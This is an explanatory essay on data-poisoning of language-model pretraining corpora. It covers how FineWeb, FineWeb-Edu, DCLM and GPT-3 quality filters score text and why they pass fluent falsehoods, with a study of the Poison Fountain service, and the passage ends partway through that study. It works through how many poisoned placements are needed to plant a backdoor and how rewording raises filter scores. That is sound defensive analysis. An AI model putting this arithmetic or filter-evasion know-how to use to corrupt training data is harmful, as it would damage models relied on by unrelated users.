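# Well-written poisoned training text and the limits of data-quality filters

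## How web text is filtered for training, and what a quality score measures

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Most of that text comes from the public web. Developers collect it automatically, and because the web is full of spam, menus, error messages and repetition, they run it through automatic filters and train on the small part that remains. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to change how a model behaves by placing text where developers may collect it for training. Such text is called poisoned text, or poison.

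Poisoned training text can give a model a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or topic, known as the trigger. It can also manipulate the model's beliefs without a trigger, by asserting a claim, such as that one car maker is better than its rival, until the model favours that claim too. Some poisoned text looks odd, such as a trigger followed by a string of random characters, but some reads like a competent article, and filters designed mainly to remove bad writing may miss it.

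### From web page to corpus

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has archived the web since 2007, storing the raw code of each page it fetches, including menus. Developers process these pages in different ways, and commercial developers seldom publish their methods. The best documented process is the one used for FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how FineWeb was built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. FineWeb's main stages follow the sequence that *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives as typical: text extraction, language identification, rule-based filtering and removal of near-duplicates.

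A blocklist of web addresses first removes adult sites. An extraction program then separates the article from the navigation and boilerplate around it. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on text they extracted themselves performed better than models trained on the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, which keeps more of the menus. Next, a small classifier estimates how likely the text is to be English, and the page passes if the estimate is at least 0.65.

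Heuristic filters come next. These are fixed rules that remove a document for some countable feature, such as its length, symbols or repetition. FineWeb inherited many of them. It took some from C4, a corpus released in 2019, including rules that drop a page for containing a curly bracket or the dummy text "lorem ipsum". Penedo and colleagues added three more. They remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, these three rules removed about 22% of the tokens the team tested them on.

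To choose these thresholds, the team computed more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse version of the same old crawl, picked the statistics on which the two versions differed, and set 16 candidate thresholds. They tested each candidate by training a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens of filtered text and running it on standard benchmarks of common sense and school knowledge. They kept the three rules that raised the scores most clearly. *FineWeb*, a long report from the team's company, Hugging Face, calls "high quality" "not a very well defined term" and treats text as lower in quality if it lowers a model's performance. This is a sensible engineering standard, but it doesn't include checking whether the surviving text is true.

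Removal of duplicates works on wording alone. The program cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words and applies 112 hash functions, which turn each run into numbers. It keeps the smallest number from each function and sorts these 112 values into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values agree in at least one group. If the documents have a share *s* of their five-word runs in common, the probability of a match is

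1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴,

which comes to 77% at *s* = 0.75 and 98.8% at *s* = 0.85. From each cluster of duplicates the program keeps one document, chosen at random.

Some pipelines also test perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gave the successive tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each in the light of the tokens before it, the perplexity is

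exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), with *N* the number of tokens.

A perplexity of 40 means that each token was, on average, about as hard for the model to predict as a random pick from 40 equally likely tokens. The pipeline behind an older corpus, CC-100, kept text that had a low perplexity under a simple model trained on Wikipedia. Fluent prose does well on this test regardless of its author's intentions, while random characters do badly. Zhang and colleagues found that text from a working poisoning service had a lower median perplexity than the pages in FineWeb.

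### The FineWeb-Edu classifier

Rules of this kind remove the worst pages. To pick out the best ones, developers add a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document, and drop the documents that score below a threshold.

FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that one such classifier selected. To build the classifier, Penedo and colleagues started from a much larger model, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and had it rate 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. The *FineWeb Datasheet*, which forms part of the paper's appendices, prints the prompt in full. Points add up, one for each criterion that a page meets:

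1. The page gives some basic information on an educational topic, even if advertising or other irrelevant matter surrounds it.
2. It addresses matters pertinent to education, though it may not align closely with educational standards and may be superficial, disorganised or incoherent.
3. It is appropriate for educational use, introduces key concepts from school curricula and is coherent, like the opening of a textbook or a basic tutorial. It may be incomplete, or partly too hard for grade-school pupils.
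4. It is highly relevant and beneficial for teaching up to grade-school level, clear and consistent in style, with little irrelevant content. It could resemble a textbook chapter with exercises and solutions.
5. It is outstanding for teaching at primary or grade school, with detailed reasoning, an easy style and thorough insight, and with nothing complex or non-educational in it.

Llama then had to justify its total in up to 100 words and state the score. The team aimed the prompt at school level so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

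Running a model of that size over 15 trillion tokens would cost far too much, so the team trained a small substitute on Llama's ratings. An embedding model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression computes a score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The embedding model has 110 million parameters and takes in at most 512 tokens (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*), so in a single pass a long page is scored on a few hundred words. Penedo and colleagues left the embedding model unchanged and fitted only the regression, on 410,000 of the ratings. They rounded its output to a whole number and kept pages that scored 3 or more, so a raw output just above 2.5 is enough.

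The classifier reached an F1 score of 82% on the 50,000 ratings held back for testing. F1 combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections into one measure, and here a decision counts as wrong if it differs from Llama's. The score therefore measures how well the classifier imitates Llama, not how good Llama's ratings were. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people rate a selection of pages using the same prompt, the people gave lower scores than a Llama model did.

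The classifier works well for its intended purpose. Hugging Face reports that the threshold of 3 removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens. Training a small model on text from this remainder raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. A threshold above 3 raised scores on knowledge tests further but lowered scores on two tests of everyday common sense, so the team chose 3 as a compromise. The method is still in use. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German language model whose makers filtered their data with ratings from a large model and a regression on Snowflake embeddings, and *It's All Training* (2026) uses the original classifier to compare corpora.

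### The DCLM classifier

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a still simpler classifier, developed through a contest. In the contest, also called DataComp-LM or DCLM, entrants filter a fixed pool of web text, train a model on the result with a fixed recipe, and compare the models on 53 tests. The full pool holds 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. The organisers' own entry, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 3.8 trillion of them, or about 1.6%.

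DCLM-Baseline's classifier uses fastText, a program that represents a document by its words and, in this case, its pairs of neighbouring words. Word order beyond those pairs doesn't affect the score. The program learns from labelled examples which words and pairs are associated with each label, and the score is its estimate of the probability that a document belongs with the positive examples. Li and colleagues trained it on 200,000 positive examples and 200,000 negative ones. Half of the positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers. The other half came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each of these examples paired a question with its top-scoring answer, which needed a score of at least 5 from readers' votes. The negatives were a random sample of web pages that had already passed heuristic filters. At this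 stage of the pipeline, DCLM-Baseline keeps the 10% of documents with the highest scores.

Li and colleagues made each of these choices by comparing benchmark scores. The language model trained on the filtered text scored 35.7 on the contest's core set of tests when the positive examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were the forum answers and instructions. Keeping 15% of documents instead of 10% gave 39.8, and keeping 20% gave 38.7. The team also tried a filter that comes closer to assessing content, by prompting a language model to judge whether a text offered "useful facts" and was free of harmful material, among other criteria. In a comparison at smaller scale, this filter scored 28.6, compared with 27.5 for no added filter and 30.2 for fastText, and it took much more computation to run. The team also found that human judgements of quality were of limited help in identifying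 good training text.

A high DCLM score means that a page's vocabulary is closer to that of instructions with answers and popular explanations than to that of an average web page. The closest thing to an accuracy check in the classifier's training was readers' votes on a Reddit forum. The negative examples were ordinary web pages, and many were presumably accurate.

### One wrong word

An illustration, which no classifier has scored, makes it easier to see where a false statement could register. Here is a short passage in the style of a school encyclopedia:

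> Photosynthesis is how green plants make their own food. It takes place mostly in the leaves, whose cells contain a green pigment called chlorophyll that absorbs energy from sunlight. The plant uses this energy to turn water from the soil and carbon dioxide from the air into a sugar called glucose, and it releases oxygen as a by-product. Nearly all animals depend on photosynthesis, either because they eat plants or because they eat other animals that do.

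Now replace "oxygen" with "nitrogen". The passage is wrong, and on the point that a pupil is most likely to remember.

One false sentence in a page about photosynthesis does not affect the first two points of the FineWeb-Edu criteria. The first point requires some basic information on an educational topic, which the page still provides because its topic is the same and its other sentences are correct. The false sentence surely conflicts with the educational standards mentioned in the second criterion, but a page earns that point even when it does not align with them closely.

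Under the third criterion, a rater has more room to penalize the error. No teacher would call the altered passage "appropriate for educational use", so a strict rater could withhold the point. But the shortcomings the criterion lists are gaps, extraneous material and excessive difficulty, and the altered passage has no more of these than the original. Under the fourth, a rater might also deny that a false lesson is "beneficial", although the features listed there (clear style, focus, the right level) are identical in the two versions. The fifth requires detailed reasoning and profound insight, so an 80-word passage would probably miss that point whichever gas it named.

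The prompt doesn't contain the words "true", "accurate" or "correct", so Llama would have to lower the passage's score for the error without being told to check for errors. A model of 70 billion parameters has certainly been trained on text saying that plants release oxygen, and it may well mark the passage down. It is much less likely to detect a wrong dosage, date or function name when few pages mention the right one. Llama also rated only the sample. The small classifier, which rates everything else, would have to reproduce Llama's lower score from a weighted sum of embedding values, with the same weights for pages on every subject. It would need some feature that separates "nitrogen" as an error about leaves from "nitrogen" as a fact about fertiliser. The design doesn't rule out such a feature, but the training doesn't specifically target it.

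The swap affects the remaining stages even less. It leaves the punctuation of every line unchanged and adds two letters to the passage. The DCLM classifier treats the passage as 80 words and 79 pairs of neighbouring words, and the swap alters three of these 159 features. The two versions share 71 of the 81 different five-word runs that occur in either. If both appeared in one crawl, FineWeb's duplicate removal would match them with a probability above 99% and then keep one at random, so the false version would have an even chance of being kept.

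Perplexity is a partial exception, because a good language model assigns "oxygen" a high probability at that place. If the model gives "nitrogen" a probability a hundred times lower, and each word counts as one token, the average in the formula rises by ln(100)/80, or 0.058. Perplexity then rises by about 6%, which is far less than the variation between honest pages.

### Three claims about filters and poison

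It is tempting to conclude from all this that filters offer no protection against well-written poison. That conclusion runs together three claims, which need different evidence and can come apart:

- Filters cannot tell poison from clean text of the same kind.
- Poison passes the filters at a high absolute rate.
- Tailoring poison to the filter adds little to its survival.

Testing whether a filter can tell poison from clean text requires comparing documents of the same kind, such as false documentation with real documentation, or planted comments with ordinary comments. The survival rate is the share of documents that remain after a filter or a whole pipeline. If poisoned and clean documents survive at equal rates, the filter does not separate them, whether those rates are high or low. A pipeline that discards nearly all technical documentation, for example, will also discard nearly all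 fake documentation without detecting that it is fake. Zhang and colleagues measured survival rates between 0.1% and 50.8% for text from a single poisoning service, depending on the pipeline, and judged that no pipeline had removed the text for its errors. Some pipelines therefore removed most of that service's poison without recognising it, while one let about half of it through.

Researchers have shown that rewording a page can raise its quality score. Tailored text has been revised using a filter's verdicts as feedback, so that it passes more often. An obvious response is to make classifiers robust to rewording. Let *p*₀ be the survival rate of untailored poison and *p*₁ that of tailored poison. A classifier perfectly robust to tailoring would reduce the survival rate of tailored poison to *p*₀ but no further, because untailored poison passes without any such rewording. Robustness to tailoring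 therefore lowers the survival rate by at most *p*₁ − *p*₀. To lower *p*₀ as well, a classifier would have to recognise untailored poison.

Revising poisoned text to pass a filter can make little difference to whether it survives. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds with feedback from a filtering pipeline, but the revisions did not significantly increase survival.

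A small difference in percentage points can still matter to the attacker. Someone who needs *n* poisoned documents in the final corpus must place about *n*/*p* of them, where *p* is the survival rate. Graf and colleagues set *n* to 250, the number that Souly and colleagues had found was enough to backdoor a pretrained model. The following table uses invented rates to show the arithmetic.

| | *p*₀ | *p*₁ | Difference | Placements without tailoring | Placements with tailoring |
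|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 50% | 55% | 5 points | 500 | 455 |
| Strict filter | 0.1% | 5.1% | 5 points | 250,000 | about 4,900 |

Tailoring raises the survival rate by five percentage points in both rows. Against the lenient filter, it spares the attacker 45 placements, and a classifier perfectly robust to tailoring would remove only one in eleven of the tailored documents that now survive. Against the strict filter, tailoring cuts the number of placements the attacker needs by a factor of about 50, and such a classifier would remove 98% of the tailored survivors. The argument that robustness to tailoring hardly matters is therefore safest where untailored poison already passes easily, since tailoring can at most double a survival rate of 50%. Where the filter is strict, one has to measure the survival rates with and without tailoring and look at their ratio.

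An attacker who places *n*/*p* documents can expect *n* to survive on average, but being 95% sure of at least 250 survivors takes about a tenth more placements when *p* is small. That estimate assumes each document passes or fails independently of the others, which is not true of near-copies. The rate *p* also has to cover every step between placement and corpus. Graf and colleagues multiply the probabilities that a page accepts outside text, that the crawler and the extraction program capture this text, and that the filters then keep it. A quality classifier affects only the third probability.

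## Unreliable news and rewritten web pages: two tests of what classifiers reward

The cleanest test of whether a quality classifier responds to truth would be to score pairs of passages that differ only in whether they are true. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The two closest studies did not use poisoned text. One compared news from reliable and unreliable outlets, so accuracy varied, at least roughly, while the kind of text stayed the same. The other rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information in them.

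### News from reliable and unreliable outlets

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality filter behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from OpenAI's description of it. The filter gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words, adds up the weights, and converts the sum into a probability that the text is of high quality. The positive examples in its training data came in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The negative examples were a random sample of Common Crawl. The rebuilt filter correctly classified 91.7% of the examples held back from training.

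To test whether the score tracked accuracy, the team used a list of outlets rated for factual reliability by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses the press. They scored about 9,900 articles from highly rated outlets and 7,700 from low-rated ones, and found no significant difference between the two distributions of scores (p = 0.085). One article from an unreliable outlet claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death by pushing grocers to turn them away, and it scored 0.93. Another opened with an official count of American births, went on to accuse a global elite of wanting to "cull the masses", and scored 0.98.

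With small samples, a p-value of 0.085 could hide a sizeable difference, but these samples were large. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which the team used, depends on *D*, the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that score below any given value. For samples of *n* and *m* articles,

p ≈ 2 exp(−2*D*² · *nm*/(*n* + *m*)),

and solving this for *D* gives about 0.019. Wherever one set the threshold, then, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that passed would have differed by no more than two percentage points. The same limit applies to GPT-3's own selection rule, which kept documents at random with a probability that rose with the score.

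Other features of a text had much larger effects. The team also scored 10,000 opinion pieces from American high-school newspapers and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Doubling the length of a piece added 9 percentage points to its score. Pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Pieces with first- or second-person pronouns, such as "I" and "you", scored 5 points lower than those without. Together these features accounted for a third of the variation in scores.

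Writing skill had little effect by comparison. Gururangan and colleagues scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the examiners' grades and the filter's scores, so grades account for about 1.4% of the variation in those scores. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a group with a tour guide averaged 0.05. The travel essays may have scored lower partly because their question tends to draw out personal experience.

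### How much the null result can bear

The news comparison is good evidence that this filter did not sort outlets by reliability. It is weaker evidence about how the filter treats false articles, because Media Bias/Fact Check rated outlets, not individual articles, and unreliable outlets also publish true ones. Suppose one in ten articles from unreliable outlets is false, reliable outlets publish no false articles, and true articles pass the filter at the same rate wherever they appear. If false articles passed 19 percentage points less often than true ones, the pass rates of the two groups of outlets would still differ by only 1.9 points, about as much as they did in the test.

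The test also has smaller problems. It compared raw scores without adjusting for topic or length. If unreliable outlets publish more about politics, which this filter scores highly, that could have offset a penalty for something else. The articles also came in batches from the same outlets, so they are weaker evidence about outlets in general than the same number of articles from separate outlets would be.

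Reliable and unreliable outlets may still write differently. In *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024*, McElroy, de Oliveira and Brogly (2025) trained classifiers to separate better outlets from worse ones. They used 1.4 million articles from 579 websites, split the sites at the median of expert ratings, and described each article by 194 features of its language. They concluded that the classifiers can separate the two groups effectively. The labels again apply to outlets rather than individual articles, so a classifier may succeed by recognizing a site's house style or usual subjects. But if an article's wording does carry some information about its source, the GPT-3 filter probably missed it because its training examples didn't require it to use that information.

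The positive examples included a lot of news, with the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post supplying more pages to the collection of Reddit links than any other sites. The negative examples came from the web at large. A classifier trained on these two sets learns to separate news from shopping pages, and an unreliable news site looks much more like news than like a shopping page. *AboutMe* (2024) reports a similar pattern across several filters. Those trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news and media websites.

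### News under current classifiers

The GPT-3 filter is old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the comparison with the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifier. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) studied a related question and found that corpora with different filtering had very similar political content, with an average correlation of 0.96. But it measured political leaning, which doesn't determine whether an outlet is accurate.

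One can't simply assume that the 2022 result carries over, because current classifiers treat news differently. *Organize the Web* (2025) describes a sorting of 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats. Each classifier then selected its highest-scoring 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the total. News articles made up 9.0% of the original text, but only 6.7% of FineWeb-Edu's selection and 3.9% of DCLM's. "Knowledge articles", which resemble encyclopedia entries, went from 3.6% of the original to 15.2% and 6.9%. These shares allow a rough calculation of how much of each format survived:

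| Format | Tokens surviving FineWeb-Edu | Tokens surviving DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles | 63% | 29% |
| Documentation | 40% | 42% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 23% | 48% |
| News articles | 11% | 7% |
| Comment sections | 8% | 22% |
| Product pages | 5% | 4% |
| All text | 15% | 15% |

A news story, true or false, would probably fail these classifiers more often than a false encyclopedia entry would. Format is only part of the reason, since knowledge articles also tend to cover subjects that the classifiers score highly.

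The same team tested how much of a classifier's usefulness comes from this kind of sorting. They trained billion-parameter models on text drawn at random, except that its mixture of topics and formats matched each classifier's selection. The mixture alone recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benchmark gain and 35% of DCLM's. The remainder depends on which pages the classifier picks within a topic and format. *Organize the Web* mentions factual errors among the things its categories do not capture, so the remainder could include some sensitivity to accuracy, though the experiment was not designed to find it.

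DCLM's low survival rate for news probably comes from its training examples. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines a classifier trained in the same way and finds that it gives many well-formed texts, especially ones resembling news, a 0% probability of being high quality. One such text listed companies' donations during the pandemic. Many of the texts given a probability of 100% were noise. The paper suggests that news is common among the web pages used as negative examples and largely absent from the positive ones, which are mostly in question-and-answer form. The positive examples also contain a good deal of code and mathematics, which a small classifier may be unable to tell from meaningless strings of symbols. The paper looked at extreme cases and did not count how often they occur.

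*Gaperon* (2025) reports the reverse effect. Its team inserted benchmark questions into a large web corpus and checked where the classifiers ranked them. The DCLM classifier put every sample from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, in the top 5% of documents. The likely reason is again their form, a short question with a direct answer. Questions with wrong answers have the same form and might well rank as high, but the experiment did not include any.

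The two classifiers also favor different websites. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the top 1,000 web domains in each classifier's selection from a single crawl and found only 368 in both. A claim that poisoned text "passes quality filters" therefore needs to specify the filter and the kind of document.

### Web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tried to change the style of web pages while keeping their information the same. They drew 100,000 pages at random from FineWeb and had Qwen 2.5, an open language model with 72 billion parameters, rewrite each in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told the model to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers from Nvidia's NemoCurator software. All three use the same embedding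 model, but Nvidia's two were trained on ratings from different large models, Mixtral and Nemotron.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Decisions reversed at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column counts pages that originally failed but passed after rewriting. The figures come from the body of the paper; the abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu instead of 6%. FineWeb-Edu's average rose the least, but at a stricter threshold of 4 it still let in about 1% of the rewritten pages. The researchers judged it the least effective of the three at keeping false positives out of the highest scores.

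In a further test of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, rewritten pages scored higher on average than the originals in all 26 subject areas. The researchers sorted FineWeb into these areas and compared the original and rewritten versions of 20,000 pages from each. In "Books and Literature", about three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored close to or above the median of the originals.

Three of the pages show how the effect of rewriting varied. The score for a customer's review of a chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, enough to pass, after Qwen changed "I" to "a user" and put the account of steeping times under an encyclopedic heading. A blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, a large increase but not enough to pass. A description of a classroom exercise on binary code was already about teaching, and making it sound more like Wikipedia left its score almost unchanged,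 at 4.15 compared with 4.17 before.

A reader would learn no more about any school subject from the second version of the tea review than from the first. The review and the haiku page both lost the word "I", which recalls the GPT-3 filter's penalty for first-person pronouns, but three pages can't establish that pronouns were the cause. The rewriting changed several things, including headings, layout and tone. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that an automatic rewrite of this many pages must contain some inaccuracies, and they treat their exact figures as approximations.

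Reversals were uncommon among rejected pages. The average rewritten page scored 1.49 on the FineWeb-Edu classifier, about one point short of the 2.5 that rounds up to a pass. Since the threshold removes 92% of FineWeb, a reversal rate of 6% of all pages means that more than nine in ten rejected pages stayed rejected after a capable model had rewritten them in good, orderly prose. Someone who plants a false review of a tea or a car can't count on good prose to get it past this classifier.

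The effect is larger in relative terms. If about 8% of pages pass unchanged and rewriting adds another 6%, up to 14% pass in total. An attacker who needs 250 documents to pass this one filter would then have to place about 1,800 instead of about 3,100. The calculation is rough, because the 92% is a share of tokens, not pages, and because some pages that passed in their original form may have failed after rewriting. It also applies only to average web pages. Poison that already reads like a textbook would presumably score high from the start, as the classroom exercise did, and gain little from rewriting.

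Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked whether the weakness came from the small classifier or from the ratings it learned from. Three master's students rated each of 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's own prompt, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, a close relative of the model that produced the original ratings. This suggests that the inflated scores come partly from the large model, and that a classifier that imitated it better would still have the problem. But the researchers chose pages for which the classifier's scores for the original and rewritten versions differed most, and spread the selection evenly across Llama's scores. The 0.77-point gap therefore describes unusually troublesome pages, and the gap on ordinary pages could be much smaller.

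The rewriting test does not show whether the classifier responds to truth as well as style. A classifier that rewards good style could still penalize false claims. Scoring thousands of matched pairs like the two photosynthesis passages would help settle the question, and it would require few resources because the classifiers are public and small.

### Why a classifier learns length and tone

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analysed the type of classifier that GPT-3 and DCLM used, which learns to separate a small set of good examples from ordinary web text. If such a classifier learned its task perfectly from equal numbers of each, its score for a text *x* would be

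*s*(*x*) = *p*_good(*x*) / (*p*_good(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*)),

where *p*_good(*x*) is the probability of that text among the good examples and *p*_web(*x*) its probability among the ordinary ones. Any feature that is more common in one set than in the other will affect the score, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

Length is one such feature. When the team took their good examples from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, the classifier gave higher scores to shorter texts, because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages. The paper's text and one of its captions differ on how the team tried to correct this. According to the caption, restricting the length of the OpenOrca examples did not help, and the preference disappeared only when the team chose ordinary web texts that were similarly short. A classifier trained with KnowledgePile as its good examples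 did not favor shorter texts, and the GPT-3 filter favored longer ones.

Sometimes a classifier's score depends on something even more trivial, such as the length of the document. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) describes how fastText, the program behind the DCLM classifier, automatically adds a marker to the end of each document and learns a weight for it as if it were a word. The marker counts for more in a short document because there are fewer words to dilute it. Short documents therefore score lower if the marker's weight is negative and higher if it is positive. The team removed the effect by setting the weight to zero.

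Accuracy could affect the score in the same way as length. Suppose, with invented figures, that among texts of a certain form 98% of the good examples are accurate, compared with 90% of ordinary web pages. False texts are then five times rarer among the good examples (2% against 10%), so a perfect classifier would divide the odds that a false text is a good example by five. A text that scored 0.90 on form alone would score 0.64 if it were false and 0.91 if it were true. If both sets were equally accurate, a text's accuracy would not affect its score, even with a perfect classifier.

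So this kind of training allows a preference for truth and may even encourage one, but falsehoods are hard to detect. A classifier that works from words and pairs of words can pick up length, pronouns and subject matter directly, whereas a wrong date or dosage looks much like a right one. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which learned from Llama's ratings, has the same difficulty, and any feature that tends to accompany high ratings, such as an impersonal tone, will raise the score it gives a page.

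### Why filtering improves models anyway

Models can do better when trained on a classifier's selections even if the classifier rewards incidental features. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered to different degrees, and measured their accuracy on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. With most sets of good examples, however, the models' ability to predict those examples improved only up to a point and then got worse, even though the filter is supposed to select text that resembles them. For two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good examples worse than models trained on unfiltered text.

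Their explanation follows from the formula, under which a text can score highly because it is common among the good examples or because it is rare among ordinary web pages. Strict filtering therefore selects text that is unlike most of the web but not necessarily typical of the good examples. When the team divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by score, stricter filtering steadily improved the models' predictions on the highest-scoring part and sharply worsened them on the lowest-scoring part. The highest-scoring part was also the closest to the benchmark questions.

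Nait Saada and colleagues then tested whether a large supply of the good text would make filtering unnecessary. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of a web corpus, which gave them a new reference set big enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set answered 50.1% of the questions correctly. They then used the same set as the good examples for another round of filtering and kept only the top 1%. A model trained on the result answered 53.8% correctly. They conclude that quality filtering is useful mainly for removing bad text at scale.

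They were less convinced that the scores measure quality in any general sense. They reasoned that if one body of text is really better than another, a model trained on it may do better even when tested on the worse text, because better text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text worse by shuffling the words in a growing share of documents, but not for web text ranked by a classifier. They think the classifier measures something closer to similarity in style or subject.

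A filter can thus be easy to manipulate and still well worth using. Most of the web text it discards is of little use to a model, and discarding it raises benchmark scores. But a few hundred well-written falsehoods in a corpus of a trillion tokens would almost certainly leave those scores unchanged, so a developer who used the scores to choose between filters could not tell which one had let the falsehoods through.

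## Poison Fountain: fluent text and code with deliberate errors

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code to damage language models, which was not the purpose of the unreliable news articles or rewritten web pages in those two studies. Futurism, a technology news site, reported in January 2026 that the project had launched the week before, but Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025. In a statement on the project's website, its members agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous insider told The Register, another news site, that the members work for large American AI companies.

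Participating website owners pass crawlers' requests on to the service, which generates a new document for each request. Most of the documents look like software documentation or working code. The insider called the project a weapon and argued that no other option is left because AI has already spread worldwide. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* objects that hospitals and banks may use models trained on narrower data with fewer security checks, so the damage from such projects could fall on people with no part in the dispute.

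People who discuss such tools disagree about whether the output would ever get into a model. Zhang and colleagues at CISPA, a German information security research centre, read 43 Reddit threads with testable claims about the output of poisoning tools and similar projects. In 11 threads someone asserted that the output passes training-data filters, and in 16 someone expected the filters to remove it. The team then tested the question directly.

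### Errors in the output

The team collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, and 98% of them were unique. They classified 968 as text and 1,003 as code, and set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable. Of 50 text documents they examined more closely, 41 were technical documentation and seven were news. The code was more elaborate than usual, with a median of 130 lines per document, compared with 66 in The Stack, a public collection of source code.

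One program should save a list if there is one and otherwise record that it is missing. The Poison Fountain version tries to save the list when it is missing and records it as missing when it is there, although its syntax is valid and every command in it exists. An otherwise ordinary baseball report covers the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. Some documentation gives advice for version 3.20 of the programming language Python, which doesn't exist either. Not all the text is fluent. One sample contains the scrambled phrase "serves success, your not your comfort".

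To estimate how common such errors are, three members of the team read 322 documents, 164 of code and 158 of text. They looked for four kinds of defect: calls to nonexistent APIs (the commands through which a program uses other software), misuse of real APIs, false factual claims, and broken logic. By majority vote, 219 documents (68.0%) had at least one defect.

| | Code | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read | 164 | 158 |
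| With at least one defect | 66.5% | 69.6% |
| With broken logic | 56.7% | 62.7% |
| Misusing a real API | 57.9% | not given |
| With a fabricated fact | not given | 41.8% |

The readers agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the audit covered only Poison Fountain's output, and the readers presumably knew that. Real code and documentation also contain errors, so some of the 68% may be errors already present in the service's source material. The scrambled phrase came from the broken-logic category, the largest for text, so an unknown share of the defective text documents contains bad writing as well as, or instead of, well-written falsehoods.

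The team also gave the same four definitions to six language models to see whether they could replace the human readers. For two annotators, kappa is

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is the share of documents on which they agree and *E* is the share on which they would agree by chance. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, marked 64.6% of the documents as defective, close to the human figure. Two annotators who marked 65% and 68% of the documents at random would agree on about 55% of them. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the humans on 77%, roughly half of the way from 55% to 100%, and its kappa was 0.48. The six models ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

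A model could therefore get the total about right while flagging the wrong documents. GPT-5.4-mini flagged about 208 documents, 11 fewer than the humans did, but its labels differed from theirs on about 74. Two other models also came within the margin of error of the human total. The models did better on nonexistent commands and false facts, which one can often check from a single line, than on broken logic and misused commands, which may require reading the whole document. None of the six was a leading model by the time the study appeared, and the team did not adjust the prompt to improve the results, so a stronger model might well do better.

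### Code survives at almost the same rate as real code

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four published filtering pipelines and ran the documents through them. FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-Baseline filter web text. The fourth was the code pipeline of StarCoder2, a family of open models for programming. The study did not cover any company's private pipeline, which may include checks that these four lack.

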